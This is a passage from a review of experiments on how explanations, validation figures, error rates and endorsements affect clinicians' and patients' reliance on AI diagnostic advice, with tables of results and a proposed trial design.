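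This is evidence against the hope of Cinà and colleagues that clinicians will notice faults by reading explanations. The fault was simple and the heat map pointed to it, but to act on it a clinician had to see that the highlighted area was bone, work out that the model was responding to age, and then discount the prediction. A sentence stating that the model overestimates pneumonia in people over 80 would probably have been easier to act on. Such a warning belongs on a label like Duke's, and a developer could write it only after testing the model by age group.

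Nagendran and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with a similar result, in which explanations did not protect clinicians from deliberately poor recommendations of antidepressants.

Most AI mistakes are less systematic than those of Jabbour's biased models. In *Fool Me Once*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) used the real mistakes of a model that reads chest X-rays, and chose the cases so that it was right 70% of the time. They recruited 85 doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but were not radiologists. Each participant judged 20 images with the AI's suggestion alone, 20 with a heat map, 20 with a written explanation, and 20 with both. The same image classifier made all the predictions, but the researchers told participants that each set used a different AI, so that a bad experience with one would not affect their view of the next.

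Three radiologists rated how much correct information each explanation contained, separately from whether the AI's answer was right. An explanation may accurately describe a shadow on the lung but attribute it to the wrong disease. Kayser and colleagues name the four combinations of correct or incorrect explanation and correct or incorrect answer.

| | Explanation mostly correct | Explanation mostly incorrect |
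|---|---|---|
| AI right | Convincing: people accept a right answer | Confusing: people doubt a right answer |
| AI wrong | Misleading: people accept a wrong answer | Revealing: people notice the mistake |

Explanations helped when their quality matched the answer's and did harm otherwise. In one case, the AI wrongly suggested bleeding into the air sacs of the lung, and a highly rated explanation led participants to agree with the AI. In another, the AI correctly suggested that the patient had inhaled food or fluid, but the explanation was poor, and participants did worse than with no explanation.

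Making explanations more accurate will not necessarily improve decisions. As the arithmetic of disagreements showed, an explanation has to make people overrule the AI more often when the AI is wrong than when it is right. It can do this only if the explanation looks worse when the AI is wrong. If every explanation accurately describes the image, the ones that accompany wrong diagnoses will be the most misleading.

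Kayser and colleagues found that written explanations alone led to significant over-reliance. Adding a heat map reduced it, and the combination was more useful than either text or a heat map alone. Perhaps the heat map let people check the text, for example when the text described fluid at the base of the lung but the heat map highlighted the top.

### Why written explanations are persuasive

Khanna and colleagues have a theory of why written explanations lead people to accept wrong answers. In their experiment, described earlier, 257 medical students at a Chinese teaching hospital chose the right drug from five for each of 15 patients. They divided 100 points among the drugs, saw advice from GPT-4o, and divided the points again. The advice was right 73.4% of the time, while the students averaged 61.7% on a similar test without AI. One group saw only the recommended drug, and another also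 saw the reasoning behind it. Two more groups saw the AI's top two choices with probabilities, one with reasoning and one without.

One patient was a 68-year-old man who had survived a heart attack and needed a drug for abnormal blood fats. The AI gave atorvastatin a 70% chance of being the right answer and fenofibrate 30%. It explained that his triglycerides were very high and that fenofibrate works particularly well against them, but that it put atorvastatin first because of his heart disease. The explanation reads well and cites the correct laboratory values, but a student who doesn't already know which consideration matters more can't tell from it whether the AI chose correctly.

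In theory, people should give advice as much weight as its accuracy deserves. If the AI's mistakes are spread evenly over the four other drugs, a recommendation should multiply the odds of the recommended drug by 0.734 / (0.266 / 4), or about 11. Khanna and colleagues add a "persuasiveness weight" that further inflates belief in the recommended answer:

ψ = exp(λ*q*)

Here *q* is the quality of the explanation and λ is how strongly the reader responds to quality. If λ is zero, ψ is 1 and a well-written explanation has no extra effect. If λ is positive, a better explanation produces a stronger belief.

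Responding to the quality of an explanation is sensible when the adviser is human, because people who are unsure tend to hesitate and hedge. A language model writes equally fluent reasoning whether it is right or wrong, so the quality of its explanation, *q*, is on average the same in both cases, and readers become more confident in both.

Suppose a student first gives the recommended drug a 5% chance. If she treats the AI as 73.4% accurate, its advice should raise her estimate to 37%. Students who saw right advice with an explanation changed their minds as if the AI were 88.2% accurate, which would raise her estimate to 61%. Students who saw wrong advice with an explanation changed their minds as if it were 79.2% accurate, which would raise it to 44%. Students who saw explanations could therefore still partly resist wrong advice, but the explanations seem to have weakened this ability, since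 they increased the size of revisions nearly three times as much when the advice was wrong as when it was right.

Explanations raised the accuracy that students implicitly attributed to the AI by 4.3 points. In total, students overestimated its accuracy by up to 15 points, so they must have been giving the AI too much weight even without explanations.

The size of the effect on accuracy is uncertain. The figures given earlier were a gain of 6.3 points when the AI was right and a loss of 4.9 when it was wrong. Another version of the same paper, *AI Transparency Paradox* by Khanna, Wang and colleagues, reports a gain of 4.3 and a loss of 4.6. Both versions report a net gain of a little over three points, which fits the larger figures (0.734 × 6.3 − 0.266 × 4.9 = 3.3) but not the smaller ones, which would give only 1.9. The direction of the effect is the same in both versions.

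When the AI was wrong, explanations lowered the students' accuracy by 3.1 points if the AI named one drug and by 6.6 points if it also gave probabilities. Khanna and colleagues suggest that a student who sees "70%" may stay cautious until she reads a convincing explanation. If so, a hospital that provides calibrated probabilities could make them less useful by adding an explanation. In a simulation Khanna and colleagues based on the results, showing explanations only when the AI's confidence was in its top 15% achieved 70% of the greatest possible benefit, compared with 52% when every answer had an explanation.

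### Formats for written advice

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues reached a more favorable conclusion about written reasoning in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026). They gave 101 American radiologists 20 published cases, each with a short description and one or two scans, and asked them to type in a diagnosis. One group worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's advice in one of three formats: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, or step-by-step reasoning leading to one diagnosis.

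Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning scored 12.2 points higher than those without AI and 7.2 points higher than those who saw a single diagnosis. Those who saw a list of diagnoses scored 2.5 points higher than those without AI, a difference that could be due to chance. The next table shows how often radiologists gave the same diagnosis as the AI (for lists, the first diagnosis), depending on whether the AI's diagnosis and explanation were right.

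| | Single diagnosis | List of five | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the AI's first diagnosis | 75% | 65% | 80% |
| Diagnosis right, explanation right | 90.1% | 87.7% | 90.8% |
| Diagnosis right, explanation wrong | 81.2% | 75.0% | 94.0% |
| Diagnosis wrong, explanation right | 25.0% | 63.3% | No cases |
| Diagnosis wrong, explanation wrong | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists identify the AI's mistakes. The table supports this only in comparison with lists, because radiologists who saw a single diagnosis rejected wrong diagnoses about as often. Those who saw step-by-step reasoning also followed correct diagnoses slightly more often when the reasoning was wrong, which would be surprising if they were checking it.

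Much of the benefit may have come from better advice. GPT-4 was right in 16 of the 20 cases when it reasoned step by step and in 15 when it gave a single diagnosis, and one extra case could account for up to five of the 7.2 points. Step-by-step reasoning kept its advantage after a statistical adjustment for the quality of the advice, but the advantage was no longer significant when the researchers kept only the cases where all three formats were equally right or wrong. In those cases, radiologists were right 94.0% of the time with step-by-step reasoning, 95.8% with lists and 89.6% with a single diagnosis.

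Radiologists often followed wrong advice when it came as a list, even though doctors normally draw up such lists to avoid settling on one diagnosis too early. In three of the seven cases where GPT-4's first diagnosis was wrong, the right one was second on the list. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options can seem like a complete set, so readers stop looking for others. However, the seven cases are not the same as the four or five that GPT-4 got wrong in the other formats, and radiologists might have made some of the wrong diagnoses without advice.

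### Expertise

A reader's ability to evaluate an explanation depends partly on what she already knows. Xu, Duhaime and colleagues tested this in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (2025; final version in Nature Medicine, August 2026) with 623 laypeople and 153 primary care physicians, who diagnosed skin conditions with an AI's help. According to HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis*, the AI showed its prediction and confidence level either alone or with similar images, a heat map, or an explanation written by a language model.

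Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that the written explanations affected laypeople most, raising their accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and lowering it by about 21% when it was wrong. If both figures are percentage points, such explanations would raise laypeople's average accuracy only if the AI were right more than about 62% of the time. Physicians' accuracy stayed steady even when a convincing explanation accompanied wrong advice. Medical students deferred to wrong advice more than physicians did.

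Xu suggests that experts compare the explanation with what they know, while less experienced people treat it as part of the evidence. A layperson may count it as a second reason to believe the answer, although it contains no new information about the patient.

Even the physicians were less resistant when they saw the AI's answer before forming their own opinion, especially if it came with a written explanation. Whether people see the AI's answer first may therefore matter when comparing experiments. The students in Khanna and colleagues' experiment committed to an answer before they saw the advice. In a hospital where the AI's answer is already on the screen when the doctor opens the record, explanations could do more harm than they did in that experiment.

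Expertise does not always protect people, though. Among Khanna and colleagues' students, explanations of wrong advice did the most harm to the more competent students who were suitably unsure of themselves, lowering their accuracy by 12.4 points. Less competent but overconfident students had a net gain of 9.9 points. The competent students may have lost more because they more often had a right answer to abandon. Also, "competent" here means a good score on ten questions, whereas the physicians in the dermatology experiment had years of practice.

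It is also hard to predict which clinicians will benefit. Nicolson and colleagues found that age, clinical experience and attitudes to AI did not predict who would improve with explanations, but with ten participants they could have detected only a very strong pattern. In the intensive-care experiment, which had 86 doctors, years of experience had little or no relationship with how closely doctors followed the AI. A hospital therefore can't assume that explanations are safe for senior staff and risky for everyone else.

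### Whether anyone can check the explanation

Some of the differences between experiments come from the type of explanation. A physician can look at what an arrow on an X-ray points to and judge it. The intensive-care doctors who learned that a patient's measurements were typical of, for example, group 412 had nothing comparable to examine. The heat maps in Jabbour's experiment were in between, because clinicians could see the highlighted area but had to guess why it mattered.

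Unfamiliar explanations are also hard to use. None of Nicolson and colleagues' participants had used heat maps to analyze images before, and sonographers usually estimate gestational age by measuring the head, not by comparing the fetus with others. One participant complained that the marked areas often had nothing to do with the image being judged. Another lost interest in the AI's predictions and stopped looking at them, and that person's average error rose by 4.4 days. Training might help, but the experiment was too short to show it.

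Researchers also choose how often the AI is wrong, and this choice can determine whether the average effect of explanations is positive. With Khanna and colleagues' larger figures, the average effect is positive when the AI is right more than 44% of the time. The separate results for right and wrong advice are therefore more informative than the average.

### Stated usefulness and actual behavior

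People's opinions of explanations are a poor guide to how explanations affect their decisions. The intensive-care doctors rated the usefulness of explanations at about two out of five on average, and those who gave higher ratings followed explained advice no more closely than the others. The radiologists in Spitzer and colleagues' study found the three formats about equally helpful, even though accuracy differed between formats.

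The ultrasound experiment seems to contradict this, because the people who found explanations helpful generally improved their estimates. The correlation was 0.74 in size, but with only ten people the true value could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.9. The two experiments also measured different things. Nagendran and colleagues compared ratings with how closely doctors followed the AI, while Nicolson and colleagues compared them with changes in accuracy. A doctor could find an explanation useful because it leads her to ignore the AI, and in that case a high rating would go with less agreement and better decisions.

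Trust and willingness to use AI also did not rise with performance. By the end of the ultrasound experiment, the AI and its explanations had reduced participants' average error by more than a third, but their agreement that they would be comfortable using such a tool in their own practice had fallen from 4.3 to 3.5 out of 5. Adding explanations left their stated trust in the algorithm about the same or slightly lower and slightly raised their confidence in their own estimates. Confidence is not a reliable sign of good judgment, since explanations made students in Khanna and colleagues' study more certain of their answers even when the AI was wrong.

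### What these experiments leave out

All of these experiments used written cases or stored images, and no patient's treatment depended on the answers. This probably makes explanations look less useful than they could be in one respect, because participants could not investigate further when an explanation gave them good reason to. The sepsis doctor, for example, can measure her patient's blood pressure again if she sees that the score depends heavily on a strange reading. On the other hand, participants generally had more time than a doctor in an emergency department, and the radiologists in Spitzer and colleagues' experiment had no time limit.

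Most of the experiments also did not test how information about the AI's performance affected participants. Gaube and colleagues, for example, told all their participants that the adviser performed as well as experts, so their experiment can't show whether the arrows would have had a larger or smaller effect without that assurance. For the same reason, these results can't show whether explanations work better or worse than validation statements.

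Limited evidence suggests that some clinicians would prefer validation to explanations. One participant in the ultrasound experiment wrote that if the algorithm had been proven accurate, "this is as much explanation as I need to use it confidently." The intensive-care doctors rated the importance of evidence from randomized trials in deciding whether to use an AI system at 3.3 out of 5. They gave lower ratings to the explanations they had just seen, but the questions were different and the explanations were not very good.

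*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports an experiment on screening for strep throat by video or photograph. Unusually, one group saw performance figures for the algorithm. The researchers set these figures at levels they considered good enough for clinical use, and they note that other values might have produced different results. They also used only correct advice, so the experiment could test whether performance figures make people more likely to accept correct advice, but not whether they help people reject incorrect advice.

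## Experiments that tell people how well the system performs

*Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* (Pálfi, Arora and Kostopoulou, 2022) reports the most direct test of a validation statement on clinicians. In the experiment, 157 British family doctors judged 20 invented patients with possible symptoms of bowel cancer. For each patient, the doctor estimated the risk of cancer, saw an algorithm's estimate, and could then revise her own.

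About half of the doctors, chosen at random, first read a short account of how researchers had built the algorithm from the records of 2.5 million patients and tested it on another large group. In that test, the algorithm "discriminated correctly between cancer and non-cancer patients approximately 90% of the time". This phrase describes an AUROC, but a doctor could easily misread it as meaning that 90% of the algorithm's estimates are right.

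The doctors' first estimates differed from the algorithm's by 16.5 percentage points on average, and the doctors then moved their estimates 10.2 points toward it. Reading about the validation had little effect on this shift, if any. After adjustment for the initial gap between doctor and algorithm, doctors who had read about the validation moved 0.4 points further than the others, with an uncertainty range from 1.2 points less to 1.9 points more. Without the adjustment, the difference was 1.4 points, which could still be due to chance.

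Most of the doctors who read the statement found it understandable and trustworthy and said they would like to have such an algorithm, but the statement barely changed their estimates. It included extra detail on how the algorithm was validated because some doctors in a pilot had asked for it.

One likely reason is that most participants already thought well of cancer risk algorithms, so a statement confirming that view gave them no reason to act differently. They had also volunteered for a study they knew was about algorithms. Doctors who were more skeptical, or who learned that the algorithm was worse than they had assumed, might have reacted more strongly.

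The experiment also included no deliberately wrong advice, so it could detect under-reliance but not over-reliance. Pálfi and colleagues think the doctors would have done best by moving almost all the way to the algorithm's estimate, but the doctors ignored it 29% of the time and adopted it unchanged 27% of the time. Even large changes in estimated risk seldom reversed a decision. *Using cancer risk algorithms to improve risk estimates and referral decisions* (Kostopoulou, Arora and Pálfi, 2022) reports that the algorithm changed the same doctors' inclination to refer 26% of the time but reversed their decision only 3% of the time.

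### A longer description of the tool

A Stanford team ran a similar test with 420 American family doctors and internists. The study's protocol, *Understanding Physician's Perspectives on AI in Health Care* (Kim, Yang and colleagues, 2024), describes information about an AI system as a "possible alternative to explainable AI". Each physician read about a 33-year-old woman with symptoms of depression or attention-deficit disorder, read about an invented tool called MedAssist, and then saw the tool's recommendation. One group read five sentences on how the hospital used the tool and which patient records the tool drew on. The other read ten, which also covered the tool's origin, training data and AUROC.

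*When Do Physicians Trust AI?* (Kim, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) found that the longer description had no significant effect on physicians' confidence, their trust in the tool, or their belief that it improved care. The largest difference was in agreement with "I am confident in this decision", which was 0.14 points higher on a five-point scale, but this was no longer significant after correcting for testing several outcomes. *Assessing the impact of AI on physician decision-making for mental health treatment* (Ryan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found that the description made no difference to physicians' decisions either.

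The recommendation itself had a large effect. Among physicians who at first did not consider the patient a good candidate for treatment, 67% changed their minds when MedAssist recommended it, compared with 18% when it advised against it. Yet only 27% of those who got the contrary recommendation said they would have decided differently without the tool. A hospital that asks its doctors how much an AI influenced them could therefore greatly underestimate its influence.

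There was no agreed right answer for these patients, so the experiment can't show whether the extra information improved anyone's judgment. The extra information was also hard to use. MedAssist placed the patient in the 52nd or 95th percentile for "compatibility" with treatment, and a physician cannot work out from an AUROC how many patients in the 95th percentile would benefit. A calibration figure would have been more useful.

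### Wrong advice from a system "on par with experts"

The experiment before the one with arrows on X-rays did include wrong advice. In *Do as AI say* (2021), Gaube, Suresh and colleagues gave 138 radiologists and 127 internists and emergency physicians eight chest X-rays, each with a suggested diagnosis. Six suggestions were right and two were wrong. Human experts had written all of them, but half of the participants read that the advice came from a "well-trained, deep-learning-based" AI whose sensitivity and specificity were "on par with experts in the field". The rest read that it came from a human radiologist, with the same claim about performance.

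Both groups of doctors often followed the wrong advice. Calculated from the published results, the acceptance rates were about 50% for radiologists and about 62% for the other physicians. Gaube and colleagues counted any disagreement with wrong advice as a correct answer, even if the doctor did not find the right diagnosis.

Everyone in the AI group read the same claim, so the experiment can't show whether the claim caused any of this over-reliance. An internist who believed the claim had a sensible reason to follow the advice, since a system as good as a radiologist probably reads X-rays better than she does. But she couldn't tell from the claim which two suggestions were wrong.

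Gaube and colleagues also describe some doctors as consistently susceptible, because 28% of radiologists and 42% of internists and emergency physicians accepted both wrong suggestions. But each doctor saw only two such cases, so chance alone would produce almost as many. If every internist and emergency physician had the same 62% chance of accepting each wrong suggestion, about 39% would accept both. A hospital therefore shouldn't assume from these figures that identifying a few susceptible doctors would solve the problem.

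The radiologists rated advice about half a point lower on a seven-point scale when they thought it came from an AI, but this belief did not significantly affect their diagnoses. By contrast, Bruun, White and colleagues found in *An online randomised controlled trial of prognosticating imminent death in advanced cancer* that clinicians gave more weight to advice that seemed to come from an algorithm than to advice from another clinician.

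### Being told and finding out

People respond more clearly to accuracy they have seen for themselves. Pálfi and colleagues describe an experiment in which people answered general-knowledge questions with a good or a poor human adviser. Nobody told them how good their adviser was, but they learned the correct answers as they went along. People with the good adviser moved 52% of the way from their own answer to the adviser's, compared with 26% for people with the poor one.

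Family doctors usually see too few cancer cases, and learn the outcomes too late, to judge an algorithm from their own patients. A hospital could instead let staff practice on past cases where the diagnosis is known. Gaube and colleagues suggest using selected cases to show where a system does well and badly, but they did not test this. The radiologists in Agarwal's experiment saw 50 examples before they started and still gave the AI too little weight, so practice may not be enough, at least when people aren't told the right answers.

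### Error rates

A hospital can report how often each kind of output is wrong instead of reporting overall accuracy or an AUROC. These error rates are closer to what a doctor wants to know when she is looking at a particular output. The false discovery rate is the share of flagged patients who do not have the condition, and the false omission rate is the share of unflagged patients who have it.

When the tool with 90% sensitivity and specificity is used in the clinic where 100 of every 1,000 patients are ill, 50% of the patients it flags are ill, and so are about 1.2% of those it clears. A radiologist could not learn these rates from the 90% figures alone. If she knew them, she would check every flag carefully and would need a strong reason to overrule an all-clear.

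Experiments that give radiologists an AI's error rates and then measure their readings are hard to find. The nearest evidence comes from people acting as jurors. According to AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*, two groups of 652 and 682 people read about a patient suing a radiologist for missing a brain bleed or a cancer. In some versions an AI had also missed it, and in others the AI had found it. Some participants also learned that the AI had a false omission rate of 1% or a false discovery rate of 50%.

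Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports that when both the radiologist and the AI had missed a brain bleed, half of the participants sided with the patient, but only a third did among those who learned the AI's false omission rate. Presumably they thought that if such a reliable system had missed the bleed, a careful radiologist could have too.

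A doctor or juror who doesn't know how common a condition was in the test can't tell whether a low false omission rate reflects a good tool or a rare disease. If only 1% of patients have a brain bleed, a tool that never flags anyone has a false omission rate of 1%. A low rate could also make people reading scans less careful when the AI gives an all-clear. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports a July 2026 study in which readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39% when an AI wrongly suggested that mammograms were clear. Eye tracking showed that they also looked at these images less closely.

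The jurors' reaction could affect radiologists even if the error rates taught radiologists nothing new. Ryan and colleagues cite a small pilot study, Bernstein and colleagues' *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, as evidence that how much physicians defer to an AI depends on whether its output goes on the patient's record. A radiologist who expects a court to see the AI's error rates may, rightly or wrongly, feel safer overruling it.

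### General warnings and specific weak spots

*The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions* (Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues, 2023) tested explanations and prior information about AI in separate experiments. In total, 92 radiologists used a five-category scale to rate how suspicious each breast looked in 15 mammograms. They could see suggestions that they believed came from an AI, and 8 of the 30 suggestions were wrong.

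In one experiment, participants got no explanation, a heat map, or a heat map and a chart of case features. In the other, everyone got both explanations, and some groups first watched a video about the strengths of AI in medicine, its weaknesses, or both. Neither the explanations nor the videos significantly changed the number of errors.

The suggestions strongly affected the radiologists' accuracy, which was 78% when the AI was right and 28% when it was wrong. Always following the AI would have raised their overall accuracy from 64% to 73%. When they disagreed with it, they were wrong 70% of the time. They followed too many of its wrong suggestions and overruled too many of its right ones, so a video that made them generally more trusting or more skeptical would have reduced one problem and made the other worse.

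This experiment is weak evidence against validation statements. The videos were about AI in general and did not tell radiologists how often this system was right. The experiment also had only 92 people in seven groups, or about 13 per group, so it could have missed a moderate effect. It is slightly better evidence that a general warning about AI's pitfalls does not protect people from wrong advice.

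A more specific warning could have a different effect, but none of the experiments with clinicians in this section included one. In Jabbour's experiment, an example would have been a warning about the pneumonia predictions for people over 80.

### Approval by an authority, and what patients choose

The best figures on endorsements come from patients. Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026), in *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, asked 3,000 American adults to imagine having a rash that an AI would diagnose from a photograph. Each person chose one clinic visit from each of six pairs. The visits differed at random in six features, so the researchers could estimate how much each feature changed the chance that people would choose a visit.

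| Feature of the visit | Compared with | Change in chance of being chosen (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| AI better than a specialist | AI worse than a general practitioner | +32.5 |
| AI about as good as a specialist | AI worse than a general practitioner | +24.8 |
| AI about as good as a general practitioner | AI worse than a general practitioner | +19.1 |
| Clinician present | No clinician | +18.4 |
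| AI trained on representative data | No information on the data | +11.9 |
| FDA approval | No approval | +11.1 |
| Certification by the Mayo Clinic | No certification | +11.1 |
| Certification by the local hospital | No certification | +7.8 |

Bracic and colleagues conclude that performing better than a specialist was nearly three times as important as FDA approval. That ratio depends heavily on the baseline, which is an AI that performs worse than a general practitioner. Hardly anyone would want such an AI, and much of the 32.5-point difference comes from avoiding it. Going from an AI as good as a general practitioner to one better than a specialist adds 13.4 points, only slightly more than FDA approval does.

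FDA approval made people more likely to choose a visit even though every description already included the AI's performance. The effect could be larger in practice, because a patient who knows only that the FDA has approved a tool may also take approval as a sign of good performance. People gave the local hospital's certification the least weight, although a local test is the most likely to show how a tool performs on patients like them.

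Some visits used an AI trained on data from disproportionately white, male and wealthy people. Participants were no less likely to choose these visits, and no less trusting of the diagnosis, than when they had no information about the data. Perhaps they assumed the worst when told nothing, or didn't see how the training data might affect their own diagnosis. A measured error rate for people with their skin color might have been easier to use.

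Patients may respond to this kind of information more than doctors do. Kim and colleagues mention that in their earlier study, a slightly longer description of an AI tool made patients more comfortable with it but had no such effect on physicians. But studies that ask patients to choose between imaginary visits measure preferences, and the patients never have to decide whether a particular diagnosis is wrong. Bracic and colleagues also did not include an explanation among the six features, so their experiment can't show how much accuracy patients would give up for one.

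### A trial that could compare the two

None of these experiments randomly assigned clinicians to get validation figures, an explanation, both or neither. The strep throat experiment came closer than most because one of its groups saw performance figures, but all the advice participants saw was correct. *Can Domain Experts Rely on AI Appropriately?* (2025), a study of radiologists reading prostate scans, notes that very few studies have examined how well AI assistance works when experts make real clinical decisions.

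A four-group trial should measure whether people make the right decision, and report separately how often they accept right advice and how often they accept wrong advice. The next table shows why, using invented results for the clinician who is right 75% of the time and the AI that is right 85% of the time. It assumes their errors are independent. The middle columns cover only the cases where the two disagree.

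| Group | Accepts right advice | Accepts wrong advice | Agreement with the AI, all cases | Correct decisions, all cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 60% | 60% | 87% | 81% |
| Validation figures | 90% | 90% | 97% | 84% |
| Explanation | 70% | 40% | 87% | 85.4% |
| Both | 95% | 65% | 95% | 87.9% |

In this example, validation figures make people follow the AI more in general, which helps because the AI performs better than they do. Explanations help them tell its right answers from its wrong ones. A researcher who measured only agreement would conclude that validation figures work and explanations have no effect. In Guo and colleagues' terms, the figures reduce reliance loss and the explanations mainly reduce discrimination loss. Real results might look quite different, and an explanation could even weaken the effect of the figures, as Khanna and colleagues suspect happens with probabilities.

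The trial should include both a strong tool and a weak one, and tell clinicians the true performance figures for each. If the clinicians are right 75% of the time, they should rely more on a tool after learning that it is right 90% of the time, and less after learning that it is right 60% of the time. If a statement makes them rely more on both tools, it is only reassuring them. An experiment with a single good tool, like the one with British family doctors, can't show whether a statement reassures clinicians or helps them judge how much to rely on a tool.

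Researchers should also ask participants how often they think the tool is right, before and after they read the figures. Pálfi and colleagues couldn't tell whether their statement had changed doctors' beliefs, because only the doctors who read it answered questions about it. If beliefs change but decisions don't, better wording is unlikely to help. If beliefs don't change, the doctors may have already known the figures, skipped them or not believed them.

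The mistakes should be ones the tool actually makes, and the explanations should come from the software. In both the X-ray experiment with arrows and the mammography experiment, a senior radiologist drew the marks that participants thought the AI had drawn. Half the participants should see the AI's answer before forming their own opinion, since the order made a difference in the dermatology experiment.

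Such a trial would have to be larger than most of those so far. Suppose each clinician sees five wrong recommendations, and the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a fall in acceptance of wrong advice from 70% to 60%. If clinicians vary about as much as those in the 2021 X-ray experiment, the trial needs roughly 215 people to test the effect of either validation figures or explanations alone. Testing whether one changes the effect of the other by 10 percentage points takes about four times as many, or 860. The Stanford team invited 10,000 physicians and got 420 usable responses, so recruiting 860 the same way would take about 20,000 invitations.

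## What clinicians say they need

An easier way to compare validation with explanations is to ask clinicians which they need. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues interviewed 24 intensive-care clinicians and recorded what they did with an AI's advice, so the clinicians' opinions can be compared with their decisions.

The clinicians thought aloud while choosing fluids and vasopressors for four sepsis patients from real records. The advice came from a copy of the AI Clinician, a research model that recommends doses for groups of similar patients, like the system in Nagendran and colleagues' experiment. Participants treated the first patient without AI and saw only a written recommendation for the second. For the third, they also saw a SHAP chart of the five measurements that most influenced the patient's group assignment. For the fourth, they saw the recommendation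 with a chart of five possible treatments, ranked by the AI's score and colored by how often doctors had chosen them. The researchers picked moments when the AI's advice differed from what most doctors had done.

Adding a SHAP chart to the AI's recommendation clearly improved participants' opinions of the AI but had no visible effect on how often they followed it. On seven-point scales, they rated the AI 0.83 points higher for usefulness and 1.08 points higher for improving their confidence when they saw the chart than when they saw the recommendation alone. They chose exactly what the AI recommended about 42% of the time with either version. Without AI, they had chosen the same treatment 33% of the time. Each percentage comes from only 24 decisions, so the gap between 33% and 42% is two decisions, and the study could have missed a moderate effect of explanations.

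Half of the participants followed some parts of the AI's advice but not others. One would have given fluids first and added the vasopressor a couple of hours later if the patient did not respond. Seven ignored the AI throughout, three accepted or rejected each recommendation as a whole, and two always accepted at least part of each recommendation. Nobody knows the best treatment for these patients, so we can't tell from the study which group relied on the AI appropriately.

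Four participants said their overall trust would depend on what they read about the tool's methods and evidence before using it. One of them would want a study in the *New England Journal of Medicine* showing better outcomes. Two participants wanted a randomized trial, while two others would have compared the outcomes of patients whose doctors accepted the advice with those of patients whose doctors did not. That comparison could easily mislead, because participants were more willing to accept surprising advice for patients who seemed stable, and stable patients tend to do better anyway.

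Participants also agreed that good evidence about the tool would not replace their judgment about a particular patient. Eleven said they would want to collect more information at the bedside, for example by raising the patient's legs to test whether more fluid would help, or by using ultrasound. One said this would provide "better quality data than the algorithm has available". Such information, which the system lacks, can justify overruling it even if it is accurate. An explanation could help a little, because a doctor who sees the list of inputs knows that the leg test isn't among them.

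### Evidence that depends on its users

Sivaraman and colleagues describe a "chicken-and-egg" problem, which they credit to earlier papers. Clinicians won't follow an AI's recommendations until a credible study shows that they work, but the study can't show this unless clinicians follow them.

If doctors often ignore an AI's recommendations, a trial can miss the benefit of following them. In an invented example, a patient has a 30% risk of dying with the treatment her doctor would have chosen and a 25% risk with the AI's. Doctors would have chosen the AI's treatment for 33% of patients anyway. If they always follow the AI, it changes treatment for the other 67%, and a trial needs about 5,700 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting the benefit. If they choose the AI's treatment for only 42% of patients, it changes treatment for 9%, and the trial needs about 320,000. A trial of ordinary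 size would probably find no benefit, and doctors would take this as a reason to keep ignoring the AI.

The problem is less serious for tools that only make predictions. Patients develop sepsis or don't, whether or not anyone reads their sepsis score. Researchers can therefore test the score in a silent trial, but they can't observe what a recommended treatment would have done for a patient who never received it.

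The explanations in this study did not noticeably increase agreement, so they may not persuade clinicians to try the tool, which is the role Kelly gives them. Sivaraman and colleagues suggest testing individual recommendations for specific types of patient and introducing them in stages. They doubt that clinicians will work out on their own where an AI is reliable, because participants' trust in it rarely varied with the type of patient. They also want trials to measure partial and delayed acceptance. A trial that counts only full agreement would miss a doctor who gives the fluids now and the vasopressor later.

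### Clinicians who put validation first

Kostick-Quenet, Lang and colleagues (2023), in *Trust criteria for artificial intelligence in health*, interviewed patients and staff about a planned calculator for people with advanced heart failure. It would predict how long a patient would survive after receiving a left ventricular assist device, an implanted heart pump. They analyzed 38 of the 40 interviews: 18 with patients, 14 with physicians and six with nurse coordinators.

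Physicians and patients talked about accuracy more than anything else, and both wanted researchers to test the calculator prospectively. Some physicians would accept about 70% accuracy, while others demanded 90% or more. One said that good predictions for 100 patients would matter more than knowing how the calculator produced them. A hundred patients would be too few by the rule of thumb mentioned earlier, which counts only cases of the rarer outcome, so a doctor who puts validation first may still accept weak evidence.

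Physicians were more demanding about whose data the model used. They pointed out that records of implanted pumps cover only patients whom a hospital had already judged suitable, and that some records describe older devices. One said one-year survival at their center had risen from 75% to the low 90s after the team changed how it managed patients. A model trained on national data might miss such an improvement.

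Kostick-Quenet and colleagues distinguish "source" explainability, which covers where the training data came from and how good and relevant they are, from "functional" explainability, which covers how the algorithm turns data into an estimate. Participants cared more about the source, and nobody asked to understand the mathematics. Information about the source is the same for every patient, so it belongs with the validation results on something like Duke's Model Facts label. Developers who hear that clinicians want "explainability" could easily build a feature-attribution chart when the clinicians wanted to know about the training data.

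Many participants also wanted to know which variables mattered most to an estimate. One physician cared little how a tool worked if it was accurate, but said that if the calculator advised against a pump that seemed right for a patient, it would be hard to change plans without seeing which variables were responsible. These views are compatible if validation persuades the physician to use the tool and an explanation helps when the physician disagrees with its output.

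Sivaraman and colleagues cite *"Hello AI"* (Cai, Winter and colleagues, 2019), a study of pathologists, as evidence that clinicians need to understand a tool's overall design and validation before they can trust it on individual cases.

Most of these participants were imagining a future tool. But Kuang, Fong and colleagues (2026), in *Primary Care Doctors' Perspectives and Experiences With a Chest X-Ray AI Triage*, interviewed 20 doctors who had already used an AI tool at a public clinic in Singapore. The software sorted chest X-rays into normal and abnormal and displayed a heat map. Doctors could act on a normal result at once, and a radiologist read every X-ray by the following day.

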